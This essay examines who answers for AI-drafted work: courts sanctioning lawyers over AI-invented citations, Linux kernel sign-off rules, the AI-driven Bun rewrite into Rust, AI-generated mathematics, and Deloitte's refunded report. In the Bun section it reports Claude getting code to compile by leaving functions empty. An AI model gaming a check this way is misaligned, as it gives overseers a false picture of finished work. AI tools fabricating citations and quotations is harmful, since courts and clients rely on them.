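Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material. It includes only cases in which somebody noticed the invented material and a court wrote about it. The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

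NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal over a mortgage foreclosure. The borrower had defaulted, the lender had won, and the borrower appealed after failing to reopen the case. His lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist, and the lender's lawyers told the court. The borrower's side replied that these were citation or formatting errors, but cited more fake cases in that reply. In a later brief, it admitted "a serious error" and cited still more. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations in all. The court upheld every order the borrower had challenged and sanctioned his lawyer.

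The lawyer had a reason to check after the first six, since the other side was now reading every citation. The rule made it easy to punish him, but it didn't get him to check. It also left much of the checking to the lender's lawyers, whose client had to pay for it.

It is hard to tell whether sanctions work more generally. New cases in the database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the drop mostly to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think the total is large, all things considered. Judges had been punishing lawyers since 2023, but the count still grew rapidly in 2025. According to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose.

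The errors are also changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but she has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the argument. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who took the quotation marks off some fabricated quotations but left the false legal claims in the brief. In November 2026 the court sanctioned him under the state's version of Rule 11.

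One US state now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That should help with invented cases, but a lawyer could comply by checking every name and page number and still misunderstand what the judges decided.

### Signing what someone else drafted

The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), involved a signer who had not done the research. One lawyer at a New York firm found the cases with ChatGPT, but he wasn't admitted to that federal court, so a colleague signed the filing without having read any of them. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

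In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer in Wyoming used his firm's own AI tool to add citations to motions, and eight of the nine cases cited were fake. Two other lawyers, one of them a senior colleague, had allowed their signatures on the motions without reading them. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each. The judge penalised those two less because they had not seen the draft, but still held them responsible because their signatures were supposed to show that they had read it.

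Courts differ more on whether to sanction the signer's employer. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that law firms were not responsible, because only the individual signer had certified the document. A 1993 amendment to Rule 11 reversed that, and a firm is now normally responsible along with its lawyer. But in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the judge used the court's general powers to disqualify three lawyers from the case, including the head of their practice group, and did not sanction the firm because it had acted reasonably. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm had made an outline with AI, and lawyers at a second firm worked it into a brief without knowing where it came from. A court-appointed official ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 and did not punish any individual.

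The English judges in *Ayinde* also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps against such filings, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

Judges put their names to other people's drafts too. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew or replaced rulings with serious errors. They later told a Senate committee chairman that an intern in one office had used ChatGPT, a law clerk in the other had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, so nobody could fine them under it, but a corrected ruling was probably more useful to the people in the lawsuits. Wingate's office now has a second person review each draft and attaches printouts of the cited cases.

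### Code that its contributor can defend

Thousands of people contribute code to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line because only a human can legally make that certification. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), senior developers agreed in late 2025 that human accountability for every change was non-negotiable.

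The line was designed to keep stolen code out of Linux, so by itself it is weak evidence that someone understood the code. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds a better test by requiring contributors to understand their whole submission and be ready to answer questions about it. If they can't defend it, the maintainers, the senior developers who decide what goes in, may reject it without a detailed review. Unlike a court's sanction, this makes contributors answer for the code before it can do any harm.

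A contributor could paste the maintainer's questions into a chatbot and send back the answers. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template policy, is meant to prevent this by requiring contributors to write their descriptions and replies in their own words. It also bars code they can't explain "line by line".

The two policies differ on disclosure. The kernel's developers want to know which tools a contributor used and which parts they affected, and warn that largely generated code will get more scrutiny. They want disclosure to cover an AI translation of a contributor's notes, which the European Commission exempts from marking. The template bans all notes about AI use, on the view that disclosure doesn't make bad code acceptable. That position is more consistent if only the signer matters. But maintainers have limited time, and knowing that a machine wrote a thousand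 lines helps them decide which code to check most closely.

"Full responsibility" here is also weaker than legal liability. The kernel's licence disclaims any warranty, so a company whose servers crash generally can't sue the contributor. A careless contributor mainly loses the maintainers' trust.

### One engineer and a million lines

Some drafts are too long for anyone to realistically read every line. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he had Claude translate Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects code containing many kinds of memory error that had plagued Bun. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

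The original had 535,496 lines. Sumner first spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude. One copy of Claude then translated each file, two more searched the result for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. In later rounds, copies of Claude worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Up to 64 copies ran at once, and 11 days after starting, Sumner merged the result into Bun's main code.

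The change added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read it, or roughly a working year. Sumner read a lot of it alongside the original code, but he mostly supervised the process. When Claude got code to compile by leaving functions empty, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the functions by hand. He also checked that the copies of Claude reviewing the code were catching real discrepancies and that the tests were running.

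So he could give good reasons for the guide, the reviews and the decision to merge, but probably not for a line picked at random. Under the kernel's rule that contributors must understand their entire submission, neither he nor anyone else working at that speed could have submitted the code.

The tests checked much of what someone would otherwise have had to check by reading the code. On Linux alone, they made nearly 1.4 million individual checks, all of which passed before the merge. The tests were unusually well suited because Sumner wanted the new program to behave like the old one, and they were written in a third language and could run against either program.

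Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, Claude set a limit to a temporary value of 64, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects hit the new limit. The tests missed the fault, but a comment beside the number called it a "stand-in", so someone who read that file would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

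Nineteen faults is a good result for a program of that size, and the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. Sumner was confident enough in the new code to merge it, but not yet to ship it as a numbered release, and the team continued security reviews and automated tests. By June, Anthropic was using it inside Claude Code, and Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found signs of it in his own copy.

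A benefits office can use only part of this method. It has no earlier program that gives the right answer to every claim, and no test can establish whether an excuse is good enough. But it could test whether the dates and sums are right and whether the summary mentions every document in the file, which would leave the officer more of her ninety seconds for everything else.

### Authors who did not have the idea

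Journals quickly settled on the rule that AI can't be an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose standards many medical journals follow, excludes chatbots because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy and integrity. arXiv, where many scientists post papers before publication, also bars AI tools from authorship. Everyone who signs a paper there takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced.

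In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper that shows how far this rule can separate responsibility from discovery. It gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and the time it needs grows only in proportion to the size of the network. For decades, computer scientists could reach that speed only by using random choices, and their best method without them was very slightly slower.

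In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Khanna and colleagues as writing that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas. They describe their own intellectual contribution to finding those ideas as minimal. They then verified the work before simplifying and clarifying it.

Readers can learn from the authors' names whom to ask about a mistake, and from the statement where the ideas came from. The authors have kept the two apart, so neither is misleading, but a reader who took the names as credit for the discovery, as readers did for centuries, would be wrong. The medical editors' rules require every author to contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to its data or analysis. Those rules don't govern computer science, but under them three people who only checked and rewrote a medical paper might not qualify as authors, which would leave the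 paper with none.

Mathematicians can also check their work with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof written in its own formal language. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, comes with Lean files and an "AI Acknowledgement" that credits two models with help on the writing. A Lean proof is stronger evidence than Bun's tests because it covers every possible case instead of a million chosen ones. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

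A draft can then be correct without its signer understanding it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, some with Lean certificates, and that at first almost nobody understood any of the proofs. Someone who signed one of these results could vouch that it was true but not explain why.

Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, holds that the researchers who present a result are responsible for its correctness. One of his reasons is that language models can produce convincing arguments with subtle gaps. This is a good reason for ordinary drafts, but it applies much less once Lean has checked the proof. He also points out that mathematicians already accept a few results, such as the classification of finite simple groups, that no single person is expected to hold in mind. In such cases they have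 usually trusted a community's checking, whereas a signature rule makes the named authors responsible for the whole text.

### Deloitte's refund

Sometimes the signer is a firm. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian branch charged the government's employment department about 440,000 Australian dollars for a review of the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal academic in Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte published a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model and removed a made-up quotation attributed to a court judgment. It also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations had not changed.

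The government got a refund from Deloitte without having to find out which employee had used the model or which partner had failed to check the references, because it had hired the firm. Jobseekers had the most to lose from a poor review of the penalty system, but they had no contract with Deloitte and no claim to the money. It also took an outsider to find the errors, after any checks the firm and the department had made.

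### Who else reads the text

The main advantage of these rules is that a judge can sanction a lawyer within weeks, without deciding how a language model works or how much of the brief it wrote. The rules also give lawyers a reason to check a draft where checking is quick. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, and a lawyer who skips it can lose much more than that. In 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

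But a signature is a promise that the signer has checked the draft, and it looks the same whether or not they have. The doctors who missed most of the planted errors in AI-drafted messages were also professionally answerable for what they sent, which gave them a reason to check but didn't help them find the errors.

The professions rely heavily on a second reader. Opposing lawyers look for mistakes because they want to win, kernel maintainers question contributors, and other researchers try to build on published proofs. A refusal letter has no such reader. The applicant may notice that it ignores her doctor's note, but she hasn't seen the summary, and she may be too ill or discouraged to appeal. A rule that simply made the officer answerable for every letter would therefore catch fewer errors than Rule 11 does. It could also turn her into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A lawyer can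 usually decline to sign a brief she hasn't had time to read, or ask the court for an extension. The officer can't refuse or delay a letter without falling behind the pace her manager has set.

### Sharing the bill with employers and suppliers

Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI, argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a law that requires oversight no person can reliably provide in effect orders people to breach their duty. Htin wants organisations that use AI to answer for how they design the reviewer's work, including whether they train reviewers on the system's typical failures. Developers would have to show that people can oversee their product. If the product caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could prove it had followed a recognised safety standard.

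He bases this on a formula from US negligence law, in which someone is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. To use invented figures for the benefits office, suppose the officer takes ten minutes to read a file, at a cost of $5, and this would catch every omission. One letter in 500 wrongly refuses a claim because of an omission, and each of these costs the applicant $2,000. The expected harm is $4 a letter, which is less than the $5 cost of reading the file, so by this formula the officer isn't careless if she skips it.

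Suppose the supplier could add a list of omitted documents to every summary for $50,000, or 50 cents a letter over 100,000 letters. If the list let officers catch half of the omissions, it would prevent $2 of harm a letter, so the supplier would be careless not to add it. Htin draws on a related principle, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That is probably the lawyer when a citation is invented, because the lawyer can look it up, but more likely the supplier when a summary omits a document.

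The formula counts a lost benefit only at its cash value, which is a poor measure of the harm to someone who can't pay her rent. Suppliers would also object, with some justification, that they can't foresee every use of a general model, and that the office chose to allow ninety seconds per letter. A supplier that can defend itself by producing safety paperwork may focus on the paperwork rather than on safety, much as an approver can focus on signing rather than on checking.

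Htin also cites the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and can ease the burden of proof when an AI system is too complex for a victim to explain what went wrong. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so an applicant who lost only money because of a bad summary would usually get nothing under the directive from the supplier.

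A signer can share liability and still have a reason to be careful. Under Rule 11, a law firm is normally held responsible along with its lawyer, so the lawyer still has a reason to read the brief and the firm has a reason to give her time to do it. A benefits office could similarly make the manager who sets the pace of approvals sign for it. Each month she would certify how many letters each officer approved, how long the officer took and how many planted errors the officer caught.
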